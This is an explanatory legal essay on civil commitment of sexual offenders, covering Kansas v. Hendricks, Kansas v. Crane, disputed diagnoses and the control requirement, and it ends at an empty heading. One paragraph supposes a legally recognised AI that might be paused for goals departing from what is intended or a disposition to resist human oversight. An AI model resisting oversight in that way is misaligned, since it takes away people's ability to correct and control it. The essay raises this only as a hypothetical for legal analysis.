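# The mental abnormality and loss-of-control requirement after Kansas v. Crane, and what could play its part in pausing an AI

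## Civil commitment and the Kansas statute

Civil commitment is confinement that a court orders because of a person's condition and the danger that condition creates, rather than as punishment for a crime. It is usually used for people with serious mental illness. Under a newer kind of commitment law, called a sexually violent predator law, a state may confine a sexual offender after his prison sentence has ended. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) and *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court worked out what the state must prove first. Besides danger, it must prove that the offender has a mental abnormality or disorder and serious difficulty controlling his behavior.

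States have two grounds for civil commitment. One is *parens patriae*, the state's power to care for citizens who cannot care for themselves, which rests on the assumption that they cannot make an informed decision about treatment. The other is the police power, the state's responsibility for public order and safety, which allows it to confine people who threaten themselves or others. Rogers (2023) writes in *Involuntary Civil Commitment*, a report for the US Congress, that states relied mainly on *parens patriae* until the mid-1970s and more on the police power after that.

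Early commitment law had few safeguards. In 1860 Elizabeth Packard's husband committed her to a state hospital under an Illinois law that let a husband commit his wife without evidence of a mental health problem. The Supreme Court later barred states from committing mentally ill people who were a danger to no one, in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975). In *Addington v. Texas* (1979) it required "clear and convincing" evidence for commitment, a standard between the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil suit and the "beyond a reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial.

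In 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court summed up its earlier cases in a three-part formula, which it repeated in *Crane*. The confinement must follow proper procedures and standards of evidence. The person must be found dangerous, meaning likely to do serious harm to himself or others in future. The state must also prove "some additional factor", such as a mental illness or a mental abnormality. This additional factor is the qualifying condition for preventive confinement.

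### Why states passed these laws

Washington passed the first modern sexually violent predator law in 1990, after several notorious sexual assaults and killings. Ordinary civil commitment gave people with serious mental disorders short-term treatment and then released them. The legislature wanted a law for a small group of extremely dangerous offenders who, it believed, had no such disorder and would not respond to such treatment. To keep someone confined, the ordinary law also required a recent overt act, which a prisoner with no access to victims would not have committed.

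Kansas copied the Washington law in 1994, including its findings. Koehle, writing in a University of Kansas law journal, thinks the likely motive was the murder of a young woman, Stephanie Schmidt. Her parents helped drive a task force on sexual offenders, and her father testified before a legislative committee. Law enforcement officials told legislators how frustrating it was to watch a man leave prison when they expected him to attack another woman or child.

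Twenty states, the District of Columbia and Congress have passed laws of this kind, according to GCN (2023), a news outlet for state and local officials. *Addressing Psychiatric Capacity through Trans-Institutionalization of Involuntarily Committed Sex Offenders*, a paper from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, also gives 20 states. The number of people held under these laws is harder to establish because no federal office has ever collected the figures.

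Sawyer (2023), of the research and advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, gives the best available total, with more than 6,000 people held in 2022. She relied on a survey by the commitment programs' own network. Four jurisdictions did not answer it, so she used older counts for them, the oldest (for the federal prison system) from 2017. Totals depend heavily on how many programs reply. *Are Civilly Detained and Committed Sexually Violent Persons Released After Age 60* reports nearly 5,000 people for 2019, but from only 16 programs. Just Future's *How many are held under “sex offender civil commitment” laws?* argues that even the commonly cited figure of 6,400 is an undercount. Just Future campaigns against the practice, but the survey does have gaps. Few new people enter in any one year, at least in Washington, where the practice began. The Washington State Office of Public Defense (2025)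 recorded ten new petitions there between July 2023 and June 2024.

### The Kansas Act

The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' current *Civil commitment of sexually violent predators; definitions* defines a sexually violent predator as a person who meets four conditions.

1. He has a conviction or a charge for a sexually violent offense. The list includes rape, aggravated sexual battery and several offenses against children, and it ends with a catch-all for any act that a court finds, beyond a reasonable doubt, to have been sexually motivated.
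2. He suffers from a mental abnormality or a personality disorder.
3. The abnormality or disorder makes him likely to commit repeated acts of sexual violence. "Likely" here means a propensity strong enough to make him a menace to others.
4. He has serious difficulty in controlling his dangerous behavior.

Under the Act, a mental abnormality is a condition, whether a person was born with it or developed it later, that affects his "emotional or volitional capacity" and makes him so prone to sexually violent offenses that he is a menace to other people's health and safety. Volitional capacity is the capacity to exercise choice or will. Mental abnormality is a legal category, not a diagnosis. The Act does not define "personality disorder".

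The Kansas Legislature's *Commitment of sexually violent predators; definitions* (2012) lacks the fourth condition, while the Kansas Statutes' *Civil commitment of sexually violent predators; definitions* (2018) includes it. So for at least ten years after *Crane*, the Kansas definition omitted an element that the Constitution required. The legislature has also rewritten its findings. The 1994 findings described offenders who did not have a mental disease suited to ordinary commitment. The version now in force, the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Kansas sexually violent predator act*, drops that statement and refers to offenders who are likely to reoffend if their abnormality or disorder is not treated.

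The procedure in the original Act looks much like a criminal trial. Sixty days before a prisoner's expected release, the agency holding him notifies the local prosecutor, who has 45 days to file a petition. A judge decides whether there is probable cause and, if so, sends the prisoner for a professional evaluation. At trial he has a right to a lawyer and his own expert, and either side can ask for a jury. The state must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than *Addington* requires.

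A commitment under the Act has no set end date and lasts until the abnormality or disorder "has so changed that the person is safe to be at large". A court reviews the case each year. If it finds probable cause to think the person has changed, it holds a hearing at which the state must again prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Leroy Hendricks

Hendricks was the first person Kansas committed under the Act. The Kansas Supreme Court's *In re the Care & Treatment of Hendricks* (1996) sets out his history. In 1955, aged about 20, he exposed himself to two girls. In 1960 he molested two boys while working for a carnival and went to prison for three years. Soon after his parole in 1963 he molested a seven-year-old girl. A hospital discharged him in 1965 as "safe to be at large", the phrase Kansas later used as its test for release. He returned to prison in 1967 for offenses against another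 boy and girl. After he was paroled in 1972, he started treatment, quit, and began abusing his stepdaughter and stepson.

In 1984 he pleaded guilty to two counts of indecent liberties with a child and was sentenced to 5 to 20 years. Under the plea agreement, the prosecution dropped a third count and did not invoke a habitual-offender law that could have tripled the sentence. In 1994, with his release due that September, the district attorney filed a petition under the new Act.

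The state called Hendricks as a witness. He agreed that he was a pedophile and was not cured. He said that when he got "stressed out", he could not control the urge to engage in sexual activity with a child. He hoped not to do it again, but said the only way to guarantee that was for him to die.

Charles Befort, the chief psychologist at the state hospital, testified that Hendricks was likely to offend again but was not mentally ill and had no personality disorder. He considered pedophilia a mental abnormality under the Act, though he conceded that this reading was open to debate. William Logan, a forensic psychiatrist who testified for Hendricks, said psychiatrists could not tell whether any given person was more likely than not to commit another sexual offense. He cited studies that found reoffending rates of 10 to 40 percent among untreated offenders.

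The judge instructed the jury in the language of the statute, which then had no separate loss-of-control element. The jurors had to decide whether Hendricks had a mental abnormality or personality disorder that made him likely to commit predatory acts of sexual violence. They unanimously found that he did.

In March 1996 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the Act. It read the U.S. Supreme Court's earlier cases as requiring mental illness as well as danger, and it found that the Act did not require mental illness and that Befort's testimony did not show it in Hendricks. In June the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, as Prison Legal News reported in *US Supreme Court to Hear Kansas Civil Commitment Case*, and a year later it reversed by five votes to four. It held that due process allows a state to commit a dangerous offender who has a mental abnormality that makes it "difficult,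 if not impossible" for him to control his dangerous behavior, whether or not the state calls that condition a mental illness. The Court also rejected Hendricks's claims of double punishment and retroactive punishment, reasoning that commitment under the Act is not punishment.

### Michael Crane

Unlike Hendricks, Crane had not settled the question of control by his own admission. On January 6, 1993, he exposed himself to an attendant in a tanning salon. About thirty minutes later, he waited until he was the only customer in a video store, then seized the clerk from behind with his genitals exposed. He squeezed her neck, ordered her three times to perform oral sex and said he was going to rape her. Then he suddenly stopped and ran out.

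Crane first received a sentence of 35 years to life, but the Kansas Supreme Court reversed his convictions for kidnapping, attempted rape and attempted sodomy. In August 1997 he pleaded guilty to a single count of aggravated sexual battery, and his conditional release date was the following January. The clerk later testified that she had accepted the plea because prosecutors told her they could use the predator law afterward to keep him confined.

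The Kansas Supreme Court's *In re Care and Treatment of Crane* (2000) recounts that the state's witnesses at the commitment trial diagnosed Crane with exhibitionism and antisocial personality disorder. The second diagnosis rests largely on a lasting pattern of disregard for the rights of others, and the psychologist Douglas Hippe found that Crane met six of its seven criteria. Hippe did not think exhibitionism alone would make anyone a sexual predator, but he thought the two conditions together made Crane one, and he pointed to incidents that were growing more frequent and more aggressive.

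The evidence on whether Crane could control his behavior was thin and mixed. Crane claimed to have been in a blackout during the video store attack, but a psychologist who examined him concluded that he had not. Leonardo Mabugat, a psychiatrist, called Crane's behavior a combination of willful and uncontrollable. Justice Antonin Scalia later wrote in his dissent that the state's experts agreed that Crane's disorder did not make him unable to control his dangerous behavior. The trial judge had been more cautious, saying that the experts "might agree" on this but that it made no difference, because the Act did not require the state to prove a lack of control.

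The jury therefore had to decide whether Crane had a conviction for aggravated sexual battery, and whether he suffered from a mental abnormality or personality disorder that made him likely, meaning more probable than not, to commit predatory acts of sexual violence if not confined. It answered yes to both questions.

The Kansas Supreme Court reversed in July 2000. The U.S. Supreme Court had overturned its ruling in *Hendricks*, and it now applied the language of that opinion literally, holding that nobody could be committed without a finding that he cannot control his dangerous behavior. Kansas appealed again, arguing that this was far too rigid. In January 2002, the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that a state need not prove a total lack of control but must prove serious difficulty in controlling behavior before committing such an offender. It vacated the Kansas ruling and sent the case back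 without deciding whether Crane met the new standard.

### The question behind the two cases

Crane's lawyers pointed out that Mabugat had estimated in a deposition that probably more than 75 percent of prison inmates have antisocial personality disorder. If he was anywhere near right, that diagnosis alone could hardly distinguish a man who belongs in civil commitment from one who belongs in the ordinary criminal courts. What purpose does the additional factor serve, and what properties must it have to serve it?

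A related question would arise if the law came to recognize some AI as a person with rights of its own. This is purely hypothetical, since no AI system is known to hold that status. Suppose the authorities wanted to pause such an AI, suspending it reversibly and keeping its weights (the learned numbers that produce its behavior) and its current state instead of deleting it. If danger alone does not justify confining a person, it might not justify pausing the AI either. A further condition would be needed, as impaired control is for Hendricks and Crane. It might be the harm the system is capable of doing, goals that depart from what its developers or the law intend, or a disposition to resist human oversight.

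## Mental abnormality as a legal category

The Kansas Act defines a mental abnormality as a condition that affects a person's emotions or will and predisposes him to sexual violence strongly enough to make him a menace to others. The definition, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) quotes in full, does not mention cognition, so on its face a false belief counts only if it also disturbs emotion or will. It specifies no disorder, symptom or method of diagnosis. Several of the leading appeals come from Wisconsin, which uses almost the same words but calls the condition a "mental disorder". Kansas lists personality disorders as a separate ground for commitment. Wisconsin does not, but Judge Ripple (2010) explained in *Michael McGee v. Byran Bartow* that its courts treat them as mental disorders under the statute.

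Ordinary commitment law uses the term "mental illness," which in Kansas covered a different group of people than "mental abnormality" did. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in his *Hendricks* dissent that the state's general commitment statute reached only those who could not make an informed decision about treatment. Hendricks knew that he was a pedophile and had a low opinion of treatment, so he apparently fell outside that statute, though he could still have a mental abnormality.

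A psychiatric diagnosis is a classification that clinicians make for treatment and research. American clinicians usually take their categories from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. Psychologists diagnosed Hendricks with pedophilia, which the manual lists, but a judge made the legal ruling that pedophilia was a mental abnormality under the Act. Many listed disorders, such as panic disorder, are unrelated to sexual violence, and courts have accepted conditions that the manual does not list.

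Legal insanity bears on guilt and is judged as of the time of the crime. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), mental illness can lead to an acquittal in Kansas only if the defendant lacked the mental state that the crime requires, for instance because he did not understand what he was doing. A man who knew what he was doing but had great trouble stopping himself is therefore guilty in Kansas and goes to prison. When his sentence ends, the state may cite that same trouble as a reason to keep him confined. The predator law also covers people acquitted on grounds of insanity, so a person can have a mental abnormality with or without being legally insane.

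### Why the Court let Kansas choose its own term

Hendricks argued that the Supreme Court's earlier cases allowed commitment only for mental illness. In his view "mental abnormality" did not qualify, because legislators had coined the term and psychiatrists did not use it.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, noted that the Court's earlier opinions had used various terms, including "emotionally disturbed", "mentally ill", "incompetency" and "insanity". He concluded that the phrase "mental illness" was "devoid of any talismanic significance". He added that the Court had always left legislatures to define medical terms that have legal consequences. "Insanity" and "competency" already had different meanings in law and psychiatry, because the law has to settle matters, such as individual responsibility, that a clinician does not.

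The U.S. Supreme Court had already upheld other commitment laws that required some condition in addition to dangerousness, including a Minnesota law of the 1930s aimed at people with a "psychopathic personality". Thomas read those conditions as limiting confinement to people whose impaired will made them dangerous beyond their control, and he found that the Kansas definition narrowed the group in the same way. A legislature may therefore call the condition what it likes, as long as the condition separates these people from other dangerous people.

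Thomas's answer to disagreement among psychiatrists is easier to dispute. He acknowledged in a footnote that they did not all regard pedophilia as a mental illness, and concluded that legislatures should have the widest latitude in exactly such areas because courts should hesitate to rewrite laws about uncertain science. This is a good reason for judges to defer to legislators on a scientific dispute, but a weaker reason to confine someone, because if the condition may not be a disorder, the state may have found only that the person is dangerous.

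Justice Anthony Kennedy, who cast one of the five votes for Kansas, saw a limit to this deference. He joined the whole opinion and observed that pedophilia was "at least described" in the DSM. But he warned that the Court's precedents would not support such a law if mental abnormality proved "too imprecise a category to offer a solid basis" for civil detention. He did not say how imprecise the category would have to be, and lawyers for committed men have relied on this warning ever since.

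Breyer dissented because he thought Kansas had punished Hendricks retroactively, but he agreed with the majority on the definition. Justices John Paul Stevens and David Souter joined that part of his opinion and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg did not, so eight of the nine justices accepted the definition. Breyer's reasons were more cautious than Thomas's. He relied on the fact that psychiatrists classed pedophilia as a serious disorder, even if they argued over the word "illness", and he thought a state could follow one reasonable professional view and reject another. He also stressed that Hendricks's abnormality was more than a long history of antisocial behavior, because it included a specific and highly unusual inability to control his actions. Five years later Breyer wrote the majority opinion in *Crane*.

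### The circularity objection

Many critics of these laws suspect that a mental abnormality is only another name for being dangerous. Their argument runs as follows.

1. The statute defines a mental abnormality by what it predisposes a person to do, which is to commit sexually violent offenses.
2. The definition also requires an effect on emotion or will, but it demands no evidence of that effect apart from the offenses.
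3. An evaluator can infer the predisposition, and the effect behind it, from the person's past offenses.
4. Those same offenses are the main evidence that he is dangerous.
5. One set of facts can therefore prove both the abnormality and the danger, and the qualifying condition may add nothing to dangerousness.

*Hendricks* supports the third and fourth steps. In explaining why commitment was not punishment, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the state could use past conduct either to show a mental abnormality or to support a finding of future danger. It did not say that the state needed different evidence for each.

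Michael McGee, a Wisconsin man convicted of rape, made a version of the argument without a lawyer. He called his diagnosis a "tautology" and said the criteria for antisocial personality disorder were "nothing but another way of saying 'Criminal'".

One reply is that the argument shows only what the definition permits. Its conclusion holds where the evaluator has only the criminal record, and often there is other evidence. In Hendricks's case, the jury also had his own account of his urges. The diagnosis of pedophilia depends on such urges, which a person can have without acting on them. Using some evidence for both diagnosis and prediction is not a fatal flaw either, since doctors often infer a condition from behavior and then use the condition to predict more of it.

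A finding of mental abnormality adds to a finding of dangerousness only if someone with the same criminal record could lack the condition. Suppose two men have identical records, each with three rape convictions. The abnormality is a further fact about one of them if an evaluator can say what would make him abnormal and the other not, and can check for it. If the record alone settles the question for both men, the finding of abnormality only repeats the finding of dangerousness.

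In *Crane*, the U.S. Supreme Court told courts to consider "the nature of the psychiatric diagnosis, and the severity of the mental abnormality itself", as well as serious difficulty in controlling behavior. Together, this evidence must distinguish the offender from the "dangerous but typical recidivist", the repeat offender whom the state leaves to the criminal law. A record of repeat offending is not enough on its own, because the typical recidivist has one too.

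Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Crane*, thought that a jury that found an abnormality making a man likely to offend again had necessarily found that he had difficulty controlling himself. On that reading the circularity objection applies in full, because an evaluator could infer the abnormality from the record and the impaired control would follow automatically. The majority prevented this by requiring a lack-of-control determination. But it did not say which diagnoses sufficed or how severe an abnormality had to be, and it left the states "considerable leeway" in defining both abnormalities and personality disorders, so lower courts have had to work out the limits one diagnosis at a time.

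### Antisocial personality disorder

Antisocial personality disorder is undisputedly in the manual, but the diagnosis is too broad. None of its criteria is specifically sexual, so a burglar can meet them as easily as a rapist, and the diagnosis is common among prisoners. It distinguishes the two men better than McGee allowed, because it requires signs of the disorder before the age of 15, which one man may have shown and the other not. But those early signs do not show that a man has any special difficulty controlling sexual violence.

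The Supreme Court was already wary of this kind of evidence in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). It refused to let Louisiana keep holding a man acquitted by reason of insanity who was no longer mentally ill but had an antisocial personality. The Court said Louisiana's reasoning would also let a state hold any convicted criminal with such a personality after he had served his sentence.

Reuben Adams relied on *Foucha* to challenge his commitment in Wisconsin. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SVP Commitments*, he argued that a state could not commit a man solely because he was a convicted sexual offender with antisocial personality disorder. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled against him in *Adams v. Bartow* (2003). The ruling gives only limited support for relying on that diagnosis, because Adams had come to federal court through habeas corpus,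 a procedure for challenging unlawful custody. He therefore had to show that the Wisconsin court had applied Supreme Court precedent unreasonably, not merely wrongly. New York's highest court has since held that the disorder cannot support a commitment by itself.

McGee did not meet the full criteria. Caton Roberts, a state psychologist, found no evidence of a disorder before McGee was 15, so he diagnosed "personality disorder not otherwise specified with antisocial features". "Not otherwise specified", or NOS, was the manual's label for cases that fit a broad class of disorders but no specific disorder within it. McGee objected that every personality disorder in the manual must begin by adolescence or early adulthood.

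The Seventh Circuit allowed the diagnosis anyway. Ripple noted that the manual's editors told clinicians to use its criteria as guidelines and not "in a cookbook fashion". He considered only whether the diagnosis was so lacking in credibility that the trial court violated McGee's rights by considering it, not whether Roberts was right.

### Paraphilia based on non-consent

A paraphilia, in the manual's general sense, is a persistent and intense sexual interest in such things as objects, suffering, children or people who do not consent. Some evaluators apply the term to a group of rapists they believe are aroused by the coercion itself. These rapists would differ from sexual sadists, who are aroused by the victim's suffering, and from men who rape because they do not care whether the victim consents.

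Psychiatrists considered adding a diagnosis of this kind, "paraphilic rapism", when they revised the manual's third edition, but rejected it in 1986. Evaluators in commitment cases then turned to the residual category and diagnosed "paraphilia NOS, nonconsent". The equivalent diagnosis in the current manual is "other specified paraphilic disorder". *Inventing Diagnosis for Civil Commitment of Rapists* (2008), a commentary in a journal of forensic psychiatry, describes the evaluators' practice as a substitute for the proposed diagnosis. Psychiatric Times' *Rape, Psychiatry, and Constitutional Rights* argues that the manual's fourth edition was never meant to include such a disorder and that evaluators cannot diagnose it reliably.

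In principle this diagnosis would separate the two men with identical records very well, because one would be aroused by force and the other would not. An evaluator could look for fantasies or statements that showed the difference, but in practice the only evidence may be the rapes. The 2000 edition of the manual described paraphilias as involving fantasies, urges "or behaviors", and an evaluator who relies on "behaviors" can diagnose a man from his convictions alone, which is the circularity the objection describes.

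McGee's trial shows how unstable the diagnosis can be, because the state's two experts disagreed about whether he had the paraphilia. Cynthia Marsh found that he did, but Roberts had considered the same diagnosis and told the court that the record did not support it. Critics also cited research in which evaluators had low agreement on paraphilia NOS.

McGee asked the Seventh Circuit to rule out the rape-related diagnosis. The court declined, for reasons that follow *Hendricks* closely. Ripple wrote that a diagnosis need not appear in the manual, because the manual's editors never meant it to settle legal questions. The profession was divided over the diagnosis, and a state may choose between reasonable professional views. Whoever decides the facts should weigh the controversy, which the other side's lawyer can bring out in cross-examination.

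The opinion also turned Kennedy's warning into something closer to a rule. Reliance on a diagnosis would violate due process if it were "so devoid of content, or so near-universal in its rejection" by professionals that it proved nothing. This diagnosis had enough defenders to pass. But the test measures professional support, and two evaluators can use a diagnosis with respectable defenders and still reach opposite answers about the same man. Cross-examination did not expose that problem in this case. McGee was representing himself and refused to take part on the second day, and nobody questioned Marsh.

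The Seventh Circuit reached the same result two months later in *Brown v. Watters* (2010), where the state relied on both the non-consent paraphilia and antisocial personality disorder. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Brown v. Watters* (2010), the court held that each diagnosis met Wisconsin's statutory definition, although the medical witnesses disagreed about whether they were disorders that justified commitment. Mitchell Hamline's *Brown v. Watters, 599 F.3d 602 (7th Cir. 2010)* (2017) records that Brown also complained that the trial court did not apply the *Daubert* standard, under which a judge screens expert evidence for reliability before a jury hears it.

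The federal trial judge in Brown's case had been less comfortable. *Federal judges question novel diagnoses used to civilly commit sex offenders* (2007) reports that judges doubted diagnoses that critics believed evaluators had invented for commitment proceedings. Dennis Doren, the psychologist who testified for the state, said he had not created the non-consent label but only reworded an existing one. The Supreme Court declined to hear McGee's case in 2010, so it has never decided whether the diagnosis is enough.

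### Hebephilia

Hebephilia is a sexual attraction to young adolescents, whereas pedophilia is an attraction to children before puberty. Circularity is less of a worry with hebephilia, because a person can have the attraction, and an evaluator can find evidence of it, even if the person has committed no offense. The dispute is over whether hebephilia is a disorder.

Todd Carta pleaded guilty to federal child pornography charges in 2002 and received a five-year sentence, according to *DSM Definitions Not Required for Mental Abnormality Under Sex Offender Civil Commitment*. The government then sought to commit him under the Adam Walsh Act, a 2006 federal law that requires a "serious mental illness, abnormality, or disorder". The phrase matches wording in *Crane*. The government's expert, Amy Phenix, diagnosed paraphilia NOS characterized by hebephilia. In 2009 a district judge ruled that the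 diagnosis did not meet the statute's requirement, because the profession did not generally accept hebephilia as a disorder.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, reversed that ruling in *United States v. Carta* (2010). When the case returned to the district court in *United States of America v. Carta*, that court restated the First Circuit's two reasons: the statute does not limit the government to conditions on which the medical community agrees, and even if it did, the manual lists paraphilia, and Carta's diagnosis was a paraphilia.

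The first reason follows from *Hendricks*. The second is weak because the manual's residual category is for conditions the manual does not list, so almost any unusual sexual interest could qualify once a clinician put it there. Critics of the diagnosis doubted that hebephilia belonged in the category.

The First Circuit did not decide whether Carta could be held, and sent the case back for the trial court to consider the remaining requirements. Dr. Bard, an expert appointed at Carta's request, had conceded that Carta had "numerous problems" but thought Carta would not have serious difficulty refraining from offending. A court that reads "abnormality" this broadly has to rely on the evidence about control to exclude typical recidivists from civil commitment.

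### The psychiatric profession's objections

In *Hendricks*, the American Psychiatric Association told the Court that the Kansas law did not satisfy the requirement of mental illness, while the Menninger Foundation, another psychiatric body, took the opposite view. According to Psychiatric News, the association and other opponents of the law objected to locking people up indefinitely in psychiatric facilities without a diagnosed mental illness or an effective treatment, and some called this an abuse of psychiatry.

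The association held the same view after *Crane*. Renee Binder, who chaired its Commission on Judicial Action, welcomed the Court's recognition that there had to be a limit on whom Kansas could commit, but repeated that civil commitment was for people with mental illness and "not for violent criminals without a mental illness". A state could answer the part of this complaint about the proper use of hospitals by holding people somewhere else. The part about diagnosis is harder to answer, because the state needs psychiatrists and psychologists to testify that the abnormality exists.

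The 2000 edition of the association's manual, which Ripple quoted, also warns that a diagnosis carries no "necessary implications regarding the individual's degree of control" over his behavior. Even when poor control is a feature of a disorder, having the disorder does not show that a particular person was unable to control himself at a particular time. The current edition repeats the warning in a statement on the manual's use in court. The warning applies to well-established diagnoses as much as disputed ones, so an evaluator who has correctly diagnosed pedophilia still needs separate evidence of how well the man can control his behavior.

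## Serious difficulty in controlling behavior

### From Pearson to Hendricks

Courts were asking about control long before *Crane*. In the late 1930s, states began to pass "sex psychopath" laws. *The Blurry Line Between "Mad" and "Bad"* (Hamilton, 2002) describes them as an attempt to divert dangerous sexual offenders from the criminal justice system to the mental health system. Minnesota's 1939 law covered people whose emotional instability, impulsiveness, poor judgment or failure to appreciate consequences made them irresponsible in sexual matters and therefore dangerous to others.

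That definition, read literally, would cover many people. The Minnesota Supreme Court narrowed it to those whose habitual sexual misconduct showed "an utter lack of power to control their sexual impulses" and who were likely to harm others as a result. It added that it would be unreasonable to apply the law to everyone guilty of sexual misconduct, or even to everyone with strong sexual inclinations.

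Charles Pearson tried to stop the proceedings against him before the local court held its hearing. In *Minnesota ex rel. Pearson v. Probate Court* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes accepted the narrowed definition as the law's meaning and held that it was not too vague. He reasoned that the condition could be proved by evidence of past conduct as well as many elements of a crime can. Because Pearson had sued so early, nobody had yet decided whether he could control himself. The Court also did not need to decide whether a law without the "utter lack of power" limit would have failed.

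In *Hendricks*, Justice Thomas cited *Pearson* as one of his precedents and then described the Kansas Act in two consecutive sentences that do not quite agree. According to the first, the abnormality makes it "difficult, if not impossible" for the person to control his dangerous behavior. The second describes the Act as narrowing confinement to people who are "unable to control their dangerousness", which sounds absolute, whereas difficulty is a matter of degree. The Kansas Supreme Court relied on the absolute version when it reversed Crane's commitment, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on "difficult" when it vacated that ruling.

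### The holding in Crane

Justice Breyer's majority opinion in *Crane* can be set out in four steps.

1. The state need not prove a total lack of control. The word "difficult" in *Hendricks* implies a matter of degree, and Breyer thought an absolute test unworkable. Even most severely ill people retain some control, so an absolute test might free highly dangerous people with severe abnormalities.
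2. The state may not commit "the type of dangerous sexual offender considered in *Hendricks*" without any lack-of-control determination. Otherwise nothing would reliably separate him from offenders who belong in the criminal courts. Breyer cited research that 40 to 60 percent of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder.
3. The state must prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior". Breyer accepted that nobody could demonstrate this with mathematical precision.
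4. Courts must view that proof in light of the diagnosis and the severity of the abnormality. Taken together, the evidence must distinguish the person from the "dangerous but typical recidivist".

The disorder must also cause the difficulty, a link lawyers call the nexus. A man with pedophilia who loses his inhibitions whenever he drinks may have serious difficulty controlling himself, but if the drinking causes that difficulty, his pedophilia does not meet this requirement.

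The fourth step is the least clear. It could mean that serious difficulty is a fixed minimum, and that the diagnosis and its severity are further evidence that the person is unlike other offenders. Or it could mean that the required degree of difficulty varies with the diagnosis, which is how Justice Scalia read it in his dissent. The wording fits the first reading better, since Breyer required "proof of serious difficulty" before he mentioned the other features. On either reading, a case with a weak diagnosis depends more on the evidence about control.

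Colb (2002), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Kansas v. Crane*, doubted that any of this would separate the two groups. She argued that most ordinary criminals have some trouble controlling their impulses, which may be why they committed crimes despite the risk of punishment. Most jurors would also say that a man who has molested children three times cannot easily control himself.

Her first point is weaker than it looks, because Breyer required more than "some" difficulty. He required enough to distinguish the person from the ordinary repeat offender, so the difficulty that ordinary offenders have cannot satisfy the test. Her second point is stronger. If jurors infer serious difficulty from repeated offending, they will find it in the ordinary repeat offender too, whatever the legal standard is.

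### Impairments of emotion

The Kansas Act covers conditions that affect emotion as well as will. Hamilton explains emotional capacity as the source of bad behavior not caused by a lack of control. The Kansas Supreme Court had classified Crane's personality disorder as emotional, so Kansas wanted to know whether it could commit a man whose impairment was purely emotional.

Breyer did not decide whether a purely emotional abnormality could justify confinement. He wrote that *Hendricks* had discussed only impaired will because it involved pedophilia, which a lay person might describe as a lack of control. He added that the Court had not drawn a clear line there between emotional and volitional abnormalities, and had not ordinarily distinguished volitional, emotional and cognitive impairments in other commitment cases. *How Little Control?*, a critical note on the decision in a Harvard law journal,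 says that *Crane* left the question of emotional abnormality open, as *Hendricks* had.

Suppose a man feels no pity or remorse and rapes women after calmly deciding that he will get away with it. His self-control is intact. If the state could commit him for his coldness alone, it could commit a large share of the prison population, which Breyer was trying to prevent. Other emotional disorders, such as attacks of rage that a man tries to resist but usually can't, cause difficulty in control and so meet the test anyway. The open question therefore matters only for people like the first man, and the reasoning of *Crane* counts against committing them, even though the holding does not expressly forbid it.

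The question matters much less in Kansas now, because the current Act requires serious difficulty in controlling behavior whether the underlying condition affects emotion or will.

### Ordinary commitment and Duane Berry

It is also unclear whether the control requirement applies to the ordinary commitment of mentally ill people. Breyer's holding concerned sexual offenders, and the Supreme Court has never extended it. The Court's older cases suggest that the requirement does not apply. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), which Breyer cited, the Court allowed the government to hold a man acquitted by reason of insanity for as long as he remained both mentally ill and dangerous, even if that was longer than any prison sentence he could have received. The Court did not mention control and, as Hamilton notes, described due process as requiring continuing mental illness and dangerousness.

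Some California courts have gone further. In *In re Howard N.* (2005), the state's Supreme Court considered a law that extended the detention of young offenders whose mental disorders made them physically dangerous. The law did not mention control, so the court read in a requirement of serious difficulty controlling behavior to keep the law constitutional. In *People v. Galindo* (2006), a California appeals court applied the same requirement to a man acquitted by reason of insanity. It pointed out that a man's failure to control his behavior did not prove that he was unable to control it.

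*United States v. Sean Wayda*, a 2020 decision of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, describes two kinds of federal commitment. Section 4246 of the federal criminal code covers a person in federal custody whose "mental disease or defect" would make his release a substantial risk to other people or their property. Section 4248 covers sexual offenders, and its definitions require that the person have serious difficulty in refraining from sexual violence or child molestation. Section 4246 has no such requirement. This difference was Congress's choice and does not settle what the Constitution requires.

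In June 2025 the Fourth Circuit affirmed the commitment of Duane Berry under section 4246, about ten years after he left a fake bomb outside a bank branch. According to Reason's *How Involuntary Commitment Could Become Indefinite Detention*, he claimed to own all the bank's assets and said he was repossessing them "in a stealth manner". The offense carried a maximum of five years in prison. A judge found him incompetent to stand trial and dismissed the charge in December 2019, but the government kept him in custody and then obtained a commitment order. The article is by someone who had filed a brief on Berry's side, so its warnings about indefinite detention are advocacy, although the basic chronology is not hard to check.

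In Berry's appeal, which was not about control, Wilkinson (2025) wrote for a unanimous panel on how section 4246 fits together with the statute that lets courts hold defendants while doctors try to restore their competence. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Stetson, Sagar and colleagues (2025) asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Their question began with the federal statutes that allow the commitment of certain people in "the custody" of the federal government. A supporting brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued on federalism grounds that Berry's case was a matter for the state government and not for federal authorities, as Reason reports. The government first declined to respond, and the Court asked it to. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Duane Letroy Berry, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), shows that the justices were due to consider the petition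 at their private conference of May 14, 2026. The Court neither granted nor denied it in its *Order List* (2026) for May 18. A denial would not be a ruling on the merits, and neither federal custody nor federalism bears on whether the control requirement applies to ordinary commitment.

The facts are still a useful test of extending *Crane* to ordinary commitment. A man who plants a fake bomb by stealth to recover a bank he thinks he owns shows no obvious weakness of will. He makes a plan and carries it out, and his problem is a false belief about who owns the bank. If the Constitution required volitional impairment in every commitment, the government would struggle to hold him however dangerous he was. Extending *Crane* would therefore mean either releasing some people whom the law has long confined or stretching "control" to cover false beliefs.

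### Justice Scalia's objections

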